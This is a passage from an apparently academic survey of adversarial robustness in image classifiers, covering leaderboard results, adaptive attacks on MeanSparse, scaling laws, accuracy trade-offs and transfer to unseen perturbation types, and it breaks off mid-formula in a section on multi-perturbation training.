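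Two stronger results are missing from it. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 using a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% on ImageNet using a method called AdvXL.

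| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Lowest reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 95.76 | 74.97 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | the same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 82.45 | 44.07 | 44.07 |
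| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best single network on RobustBench | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | the same network with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half the size of the others, so the 71.0% there does not show that ImageNet has become nearly as easy as CIFAR-10.

### MeanSparse under an adaptive attack

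MeanSparse adds an operation before the activation functions of a network that has already been adversarially trained. For each internal feature, the operation replaces values within a set threshold of the feature's average with the average itself and leaves other values unchanged. If the average is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.05, a value of 0.43 becomes 0.40, while 0.50 stays the same. The idea is that small deviations matter little for recognising the picture but carry much of an adversarial perturbation.

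*VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack column of the RobustBench leaderboard, so it lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. But the MeanSparse operation is flat near the average, so its gradient there is zero, and BPDA was designed to get around such steps. RobustBench also records an adaptive attack that combines BPDA with Auto-PGD, which reduces the figure to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. On another CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows an apparent gain of two points becoming a small loss under the adaptive attack.

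Other additions of this kind need the same scrutiny. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changes the last step of a robust network so that it chooses the class whose typical features are nearest to the input's. Some of these typical features depend on the network's provisional predictions and jump when a prediction changes, which makes ordinary gradient attacks unreliable. Wang therefore tested the method with both AutoAttack and attacks computed on several substitute models, and reports gains on existing robust networks.

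### Where the gains came from

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from synthetic pictures. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, can produce millions of new examples from a training set of 50,000. The RobustBench entries for one large network, WideResNet-70-16, show how much this helped:

| Added training pictures | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.14 |
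| 1 million synthetic | 64.20 |
| 100 million synthetic | 66.10 |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better diffusion model | 70.69 |

The training recipes also differ, so not all of the 13.5 points are due to the data. But the last two rows suggest that image quality matters more than quantity once there are tens of millions of images.

Wu and colleagues varied only the share of synthetic images in the training data. Their smaller transformer scored 56.9% under 40-step PGD when trained on real images alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Robust overfitting probably explains some of this difference, because the real-only network trained on the same 50,000 images for 1,000 epochs without early stopping. Synthetic data likely helps in large part by preventing such overfitting.

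Larger networks and longer training begin to improve robustness when there is plenty of data. The smaller transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. A larger one reached 72.17% after the same number of epochs, and the smaller one reached 72.52% after 6,000. The larger network reached the record of 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on data for ImageNet, although they used real pictures. The largest transformer in their comparison was only 0.2 points more accurate under 20-step PGD than the second largest when both were trained on the standard 1.28 million pictures, but 2.2 points more accurate when both were trained on about 13 million. They trained their final model, which has a billion weights, on a collection of more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no class labels, so they used a separate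 language network to turn the captions into training targets.

AdvXL made training at this scale practical by doing most of it with a weak attack, one-step PGD, on small images, then training briefly with three steps at full resolution. In a test on a smaller network, using one step instead of three in the first stage made no difference to final robust accuracy. The 4/255 budget may explain why one-step training is safe here, since it is less likely to collapse at small budgets. AdvXL still took about 12 times the compute of the previous best ImageNet model, which it beat by 11.4 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times more compute again.

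### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures from seven versions of three generators. The pictures varied widely in quality as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. They showed almost every network each picture only once, to measure the value of new data.

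They then fitted formulas to the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked pictures. One of them is

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. Better pictures lower both B and E. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however much compute goes into training. In this fit, E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect pictures.

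The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the size of the network and the size of the dataset. When the pictures are good, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was therefore too large for its training set. It reached 70.69%, while a network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same compute, reached 71.59%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network with more compute and reached 73.71%.

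The fit levels off near 90% when converted from loss to accuracy, and the paper estimates human performance at about 90% too. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The paper's record network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude is fragile, and this one applies only to WideResNets trained with this recipe. Wu and colleagues' transformer does slightly better with fewer synthetic images. This suggests that a different architecture can shift the curve, but it does not contradict the finding that each further point requires substantial resources.

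### Pictures that no longer show their label

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures had no right answer. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people also labelled the clean versions, and were about 25% less accurate on the attacked ones.

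On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled correctly all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into a convincing image of something else.

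The human figure of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau, but this is weaker support than it seems. The sample was only three labellers, all from the research team and so with a stake in the result. The attack was aimed at a network rather than at people, so the figure depends on which network was targeted. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do. Shared errors also don't show that robust networks group pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which studied ImageNet classifiers, concludes that robust networks don't necessarily do so.

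Invalid pictures, which no longer show the right object, also account for little of the current shortfall. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Nearly three quarters of the network's errors are on valid pictures.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, using several ordinary models as baselines. It subtracts the ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

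| Dataset and budget | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model is the accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model over the most accurate one available. This gap reflects more than adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often also have better architectures and more training data. The median depends on which models are listed. The ImageNet list includes models trained on only one or a few examples of each class, and their accuracies, as low as 38.1%, pull the median down.

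Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of training. But about half of the robust models use an architecture for which nobody has published a result from ordinary training, so *VanillaBench* substitutes a similar one. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The last column excludes these substitutions, which leaves only 10 of 38 models on CIFAR-100. Even exact matches can understate the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images, since many robust models were trained on synthetic data that the ordinary ones did not have.

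The loss of clean accuracy from robustness training has also shrunk over the years, which averages over the whole period obscure. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench includes an ordinarily trained WideResNet with 94.78% clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network is 7.6 points below it, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points below. Wu and colleagues' transformer is a point above it, but 3.7 points below the best result from ordinary training, 99.5%. Progress has been smaller on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models average 21 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinarily trained model.

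### Must robustness and accuracy conflict?

In 2019, Tsipras and co-workers argued that some conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time, while each of many weak inputs is almost pure noise, with an average of, say, 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak inputs, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak inputs. But an attacker who can move every input by 0.06 can shift that average from +0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1. In general, if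 the strong input is right with probability p and a classifier has clean accuracy 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The proof is sound, but it applies to real pictures only if they, like the example, have no strong feature that is reliable enough. Pang and co-workers replied in 2022 that part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from defining robust error so that the output must stay the same across the whole perturbation set, even where the right probabilities change. But their best CIFAR-10 model had 89.0% clean accuracy, so a better definition did not remove the loss of accuracy in practice.

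Experiments with more data show more clearly that much of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in earlier work came from too little data. In the AdvXL experiments, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% for the smallest setup to 83.3% for a much larger one, and robust accuracy rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. Wu and colleagues also found that raising the TRADES weight on robustness from 3 to 6 slightly lowered both accuracies, whereas in the original TRADES experiments raising the weight improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

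Combining networks further reduces the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. The best single network on that list is nearly eight points lower in clean accuracy and less than one point higher in robust accuracy.

Some conflict between robustness and accuracy probably remains. If an allowed perturbation can make a horse look like a different animal, a classifier that keeps the label "horse" no longer describes what the picture shows. The test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this affects about 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a smaller budget should affect fewer.

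### When a robust model makes fewer errors

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of inputs is adversarial. Let C be the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up and R the robust accuracy that it gains, both in percentage points. The robust model makes more errors on the clean inputs, by C(1 − q), and fewer on the attacked ones, by Rq. These are equal when

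q = C / (C + R)

The ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has clean accuracy 1.10 points lower (C) and robust accuracy 73.71 points higher (R), so it makes fewer errors once more than 1.5% of inputs are attacked. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacked, the robust network makes about 652 errors and the ordinary one 617. At 2%, the counts are about 672 and 712.

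The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs, assuming that every ordinary model has no robust accuracy.

| Robust model | Clean accuracy of the ordinary model (%) | C | R | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 94.78 | 7.64 | 44.04 | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 94.78 | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 99.50 | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% |
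| CIFAR-100, best single network on RobustBench | 80.75 | 5.53 | 42.66 | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, best single network on RobustBench | 96.08 | 20.86 | 42.66 | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, AdvXL | 91.0 | 7.1 | 71.0 | 9.1% |

The choice of ordinary model matters as much here as it does in *VanillaBench*. The appropriate threshold is 7.3% for someone who could deploy the 99.5% model and 1.5% for someone limited to a standard WideResNet.

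These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, R in the formula becomes kR. With k = 10, the 1.5% threshold drops to 0.15%, or about one input in 670.

The calculation also assumes that attackers know the model, stay within the budget and cannot choose which picture to alter. A weaker attacker would fool the ordinary model less often, which raises the threshold. The robust model fails on about 26% of attacked pictures, so an attacker who needs only one success and can try ten unrelated pictures will succeed about 95% of the time.

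## How a trained model fares against perturbations it was not trained on

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is measured against ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255. An attacker who can warp a picture, recolour it or stick something on it is not bound by that limit. Training on small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes usually gives a model some resistance to unseen perturbations (types not used in training), but much less than to the type it was trained on. It gives almost no resistance to some occlusions, and a model trained with a large ℓ∞ budget resists other types less well than one trained with a moderate budget.

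### How the perturbation sets overlap

For CIFAR-10 pictures, neither the set of perturbations within the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 nor the set within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An attacker held to the ℓ2 limit can change just ten values, each by 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, which is five times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, divided evenly, breaks the ℓ∞ limit whenever it falls on fewer than about 254 values, or 8% of the picture.

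Whether an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 attack does more damage to a linear classifier depends on how many inputs the classifier uses. If k of its weights have size w and the rest are zero, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 8/255 × kw, and an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 can shift it by 0.5 × √k × w. With all 3,072 weights in use, the shifts are 96.4w and 27.7w, so the ℓ∞ attack is stronger. With only ten in use, they are 0.31w and 1.58w, and the ℓ2 attack is five times as strong. Adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which can push the classifier towards using so few inputs that the ℓ2 attack does more damage.

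Spatial changes lie far outside both sets. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels (96 values) from one extreme to the other. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 9.8, nearly twenty times the usual ℓ2 budget, though a person would hardly notice it.

The geometry shows only that training on one set of perturbations does not cover the other. A network may still learn features that hold up outside the set it trained on, so how much robustness transfers has to be measured experimentally.

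### Measuring transfer between types

Budgets for different perturbation types have different units, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore tested each type at many sizes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used 32 attacks of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic and JPEG. The elastic attack warps the picture with a smooth field of small displacements. The JPEG attack changes the coefficients that the JPEG format uses to store a picture.

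For each type of perturbation, the smallest size had to be harmless to a network trained on that type. The largest had to cause many errors even in such a network, or confuse people. Kang and colleagues showed that a badly chosen range of sizes can make one type look stronger than it is, and they drew only conclusions that did not depend on matching the sizes of one type to those of another.

Training on elastic changes transferred poorly. Training on larger elastic changes raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other types. Training on ℓ2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against every other type. The elastic result is less certain than the ℓ2 result because Kang and colleagues doubted that their elastic attack had found the most harmful warps, even with 100 steps.

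A second paper from the same year turned this design into a benchmark. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added attacks that draw fog, snow or Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes) over the picture and optimise the details to cause errors. They trained 48 models and scored each one against each attack over six sizes:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

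A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as it would be if it had been trained on the attack itself. The unseen score in the next table is the average over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
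| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

In a much revised version of that paper, which still carries the 2019 date and title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and began using all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They mainly measure average accuracy against eight of the attacks at a medium size. They checked with human viewers that pictures altered at this size still show their subject.

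### Results by type

The first four rows below give scores from Kang and colleagues. The other rows, except those for rotations, patches and fog, give the percentage of images that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues. These networks were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 5.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | Effect of training |
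|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, mostly above the training budget of 1/255 | 7.3 | 46.4 | – | helps |
| ℓ2, mostly above the training budget of 0.6 | 17.2 | – | 49.4 | helps |
| ℓ2, after ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 17.2 | 73.6 | – | helps a lot |
| ℓ∞, after ℓ2 training at 9.4 | 7.3 | – | 79.6 | helps a lot |
| Elastic warps | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | helps a little |
| Rotations and shifts | – | – | – | weaknesses remain |
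| Patches | – | – | – | probably little |
| Coloured polygons laid over the picture | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | almost none |
| Gabor noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | almost none |
| Colour channels shifted in bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | helps |
| Wood-grain texture | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | helps |
| JPEG coefficients | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | helps, mostly with ℓ2 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | helps a little |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | helps |
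| Fog | – | – | – | no substantial gain with ℓ2 |

**Larger budgets.** A trained model keeps some robustness to perturbations larger than its training budget. The network trained at 1/255 scored 46.4 across ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, about half the score of the network trained at 16/255. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the model and the task. It fell much more abruptly for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

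**Other norms.** Whether ℓ∞ training helps or harms ℓ2 robustness depends on whether the network is compared with an undefended one or with one trained at a smaller budget. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, describe a trade-off in which improving ℓ∞ robustness usually reduces ℓ2 robustness. Kang's networks show this trade-off only above a moderate budget. The ℓ2 score was 17.2 with ordinary training, 73.6 with a budget of 4/255, and 41.9 with a budget of 32/255, which is still more than twice the undefended network's score.

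Training on ℓ2 looks better in most of these averages, but the advantage is uneven. In the eight-attack test of Kaufmann and colleagues, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.0%. Without the JPEG attack, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 and 10.4% for ℓ∞. The JPEG attack probably favors ℓ2 training because the JPEG transform works much like a rotation of each small block of pixel values. A rotation preserves ℓ2 length but not the size of the largest entry, so an ℓ2-trained network has already been trained on changes of about the same length. On CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic training images, the two kinds of training scored about the same, with 51.2% for ℓ2 and 51.5% for ℓ∞.

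Engstrom and co-workers found in 2017 that models trained on ℓ∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts, and Kang and colleagues gave this result as a reason for their study. Elastic warps are a stronger attack than rotating or shifting the whole picture because they move each pixel separately, which gives the attacker many more choices. These warps left both adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with about 12% accuracy, which is better than 4.4% but of little practical use.

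A patch is a small printed pattern that an attacker can place in a scene. It changes few pixels but can change them completely, so it exceeds both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 limits. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten existing patches to pictures for ten ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 64.6% to 8.4% for AlexNet, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for a vision transformer. The patches had been optimised against AlexNet and two other old networks, so a patch optimised against the transformer would probably reduce its accuracy more.

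Adding random noise made the patches more effective. With impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the ResNet-50's accuracy dropped to 12.5%. Noise alone would cause some of those errors, but the attack's success rate also rose from 7.0% to 30.3%. That rate appears to count only images given the label the patch was made to produce, which random noise alone would rarely cause.

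Kumar and Agarwal tested no adversarially trained classifiers, so their figures do not show whether ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training helps against patches. The nearest evidence comes from the attack that lays coloured polygons over a picture. Like a patch attack, it covers parts of the subject, and neither kind of training raised accuracy against it above 1%. A larger, ℓ∞-trained vision transformer reached 8.1%, and DINOv2, a large transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures without adversarial training, reached 46.2%.

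**Colour and texture.** Both kinds of training helped against the wood-grain attack, which adds concentric rings, and against the attack that shifts the colour channels. Here too, attacks are stronger when they can search a wider range of changes. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) found in *MultiRobustBench* that changing the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast of a whole picture is a much weaker attack than choosing a new colour for each pixel, even when neighbouring pixels must change in similar ways.

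**Natural corruptions.** The snow, fog and pixelation in these tests are worst cases, in which the attacker tunes each flake or block. Random versions do much less damage, and resistance to them is a different property. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C, a standard set of random blur, noise and weather effects, correlates with accuracy under untuned versions of their attacks. Under the tuned versions, models behave more as they do under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Better resistance to tuned snow is therefore only weak evidence of better resistance to real snow. In Kang's benchmark, tuned fog was the only unseen attack type against which ℓ2 training brought no substantial gain.

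In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings aimed at single birds. For adversarial training, they perturbed the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. They then tested the networks on natural changes, using unperturbed, unattended recordings of whole soundscapes with different microphones, background noise and overlapping calls. Adversarial training improved average precision across species by up to 10.5% in relative terms compared with ordinary training under the same settings.

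Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here clean accuracy rose, probably because the clean test data differ so much from the training data that sturdier features help more than they hurt. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, which is known to help generalisation, so the perturbed inputs may not account for the whole gain.

### Average and worst case

An attacker who can choose among several types of attack will choose the one that works best, so an average score is a poor guide to security. Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, two kinds of warping, per-pixel recolouring, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by LPIPS. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features inside a trained network, and it agrees with human judgement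 better than the norms do.

The model's score on each attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. Its overall score was either the average or the lowest of these percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average ratio | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 | below 2.47 |
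| Second on average, trained on ℓ2 alone with synthetic data | 91.79 | 65.44 | below 2.47 |
| Best in the worst case, trained on LPIPS changes | 72.47 | below 63.54 | 3.30 |

The average ratios look respectable. The model trained on ℓ2 alone comes within 2.4 points of the winner, which trained on three norms, and beats a version of the winner trained without extra data. But every model does very badly against at least one attack. If the ResNet-18 trained on a given attack reached 40% accuracy against it, a model with a ratio of 3.30 would reach only 1.3%, while guessing among the ten classes would score at least 10%.

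Part of this collapse comes from the size of the perturbations as well as their type. The strengths go up to 0.1 for ℓ∞ changes, three times the limit used in training, and 2.5 for ℓ2 changes, five times the limit. The lowest ratio therefore mixes unfamiliar types with familiar types at unfamiliar sizes. Scores for single types separate the effects of type and size somewhat better. Warps were the hardest type. The best model averaged only 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against a related attack that moves each pixel. The best model against elastic attacks had trained on ℓ∞ changes with synthetic data, even though ℓ2 training did better in the overall ranking by average.

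Talluri found a smaller but still large difference on leading CIFAR-10 models, with worst-case robustness across several norms 23.5 percentage points below the average.

More training or more data can widen the gap between the average and lowest ratios, which the average alone doesn't show. When Dai and colleagues trained networks on LPIPS changes for longer, the average ratio rose but the lowest fell, because robustness to elastic attacks declined while robustness to the other types improved. Adding a million synthetic images clearly raised the average but barely changed the lowest ratio.

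### Architecture, pre-training and optimisation

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the largest comparison of design choices for unseen perturbations. It adapts 40 pretrained models to six small datasets covering everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite pictures, using two losses and three ways of adapting each model. All 1,440 resulting configurations were trained on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

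The tests cover 23 perturbation types. Twelve come from running the four attacks in AutoAttack under each of three norms, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. The other eleven are random corruptions, including snow, noise, blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The ℓ∞ attacks match the training budget, so only 19 of the 23 types are unseen. The comparison includes no ordinarily trained models, so it shows which adversarially trained models do best but not how much adversarial training contributed.

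The study reduces the results for each dataset to five accuracies: one for clean pictures and four for the 23 perturbation types, with one for each norm and one for the corruptions. It then adds up all thirty accuracies. The best total was 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole picture), achieved it using the TRADES loss and supervised pre-training on about 22,000 ImageNet classes. On the everyday objects and the satellite pictures, the best configurations stayed above 80% on all five measures.

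| Choice | What did best |
|---|---|
| Architecture | convolutional networks overall; mixtures of convolution and attention among small models |
| Size | large models, with 80 to 90 million weights |
| Pre-training | supervised, on a large dataset, when training can update every weight for 50 epochs |
| Pre-training with little compute | adversarial |
| Adaptation | updating every weight for 50 epochs |
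| Loss | TRADES, especially for large convolutional and mixed models |

Whether adversarial pre-training is the best starting point depends on the compute available for adaptation. With five epochs of training, or with only the final layer trained, the three best models had all been adversarially pre-trained, but when every weight was trained for 50 epochs, the best adversarially pre-trained model ranked ninth. Long adaptation probably gives an ordinary model time to gain the robustness that the others start with while keeping the benefit of its richer pre-training. The highest total score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than after five epochs and 53% higher than with only the final layer trained.

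The study suggests adapting an adversarially pretrained model with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. Switching losses produced the best result on five of the six datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant, so it is reasonable to try without assuming it will help.

The finding on size conflicts with the results of Dai and colleagues, whose smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, transferred better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the perturbation type used in training. Dai's networks started from random weights and were trained only on small CIFAR-10 images, while the larger models in the *Guide* were pre-trained on much bigger datasets. Dai's tests also included optimised warps, which the *Guide* left out. Size may well help only when pre-training gives a large network general features to preserve.

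Changes to ordinary training also help against unseen attacks, often without lowering clean accuracy. In tests by Kang and colleagues, AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training picture, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's unseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The best ℓ2-trained network's unseen score was still more than twice as high. Such changes can also be combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which mixes fractals and similar patterns into training pictures. Average accuracy against their attacks was 15.0% with PixMix alone, 37.3% with ℓ∞ training alone and 45.1% with both. Clean accuracy was also two points higher with both than with ℓ∞ training alone.

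### Is ℓp robustness a useful stand-in for real attacks?

Researchers write ℓp for the family of norms that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Few real attackers care about any of these norms. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Other researchers have fooled classifiers with printed eyeglass frames, stickers and 3D-printed objects. Researchers disagree about whether ℓp tests still predict how a model will cope with such attacks.

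The main evidence against using ℓ∞ robustness to predict robustness to unseen attacks comes from models that rank differently on the two measures. In Kang's experiments, raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but cut the unseen score from 42.3 to 31.8. A researcher who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have picked the model with the lower unseen score and 13 points less clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues also report on models with no ℓ∞ robustness. One of these, ConvNeXt-V2-Large with ordinary training, scored 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and averaged 19.2% against their eight attacks. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 38.9% and 10.0% on the same tests.

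That second comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the two networks also differ in size, design and pre-training. The same paper allows a fairer comparison between two ConvNeXt models of about the same size. The ordinary one, with 89 million weights, averaged 9.7% accuracy against the eight attacks, while the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt-Base averaged 22.3%. ℓ∞ training therefore more than doubled average accuracy against attacks that look nothing like ℓ∞ changes, although clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 76.1%.

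Correlations also support the use of ℓp tests. Kaufmann and colleagues describe ℓp robustness as "correlated, but distinct" from robustness to their attacks. In the *Guide*, model rankings under the five measures had an average correlation of 0.80 in absolute value. But three of the five are ℓp tests and a fourth is clean accuracy, so this figure is weak evidence about warps or patches. The correlation was also weaker for small models (0.61) than for large ones (0.85).

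Both sides can be right because they use ℓp accuracy to answer different questions. A rise in ℓ∞ accuracy from near zero, with the architecture and data held fixed, is good evidence of wider resistance. A gain of a few points at the top of a leaderboard is not, especially if it comes from a larger training budget, and no ℓp result rules out the possibility that a single type of attack defeats the model. Kaufmann and colleagues propose their own average as a better measure of progress, but an average can also hide a failure against one attack. DINOv2 had the highest average of the models they highlight, at 27.7%, but classified only 14.2% of images correctly under the snow attack.

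## Training against several perturbation types at once

An attacker facing a model trained on one type of perturbation can switch to another. When Talluri tested RobustBench models under several norms, those trained on ℓ∞ perturbations were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. The direct remedy is to include more types in the training attack, but this takes more computing time and somewhat lowers accuracy on each type.

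The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack type tested.

### Ways to combine attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two objectives. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the perturbation sets of the n types. Worst-case training attacks each picture with every type and trains on the version with the highest loss:

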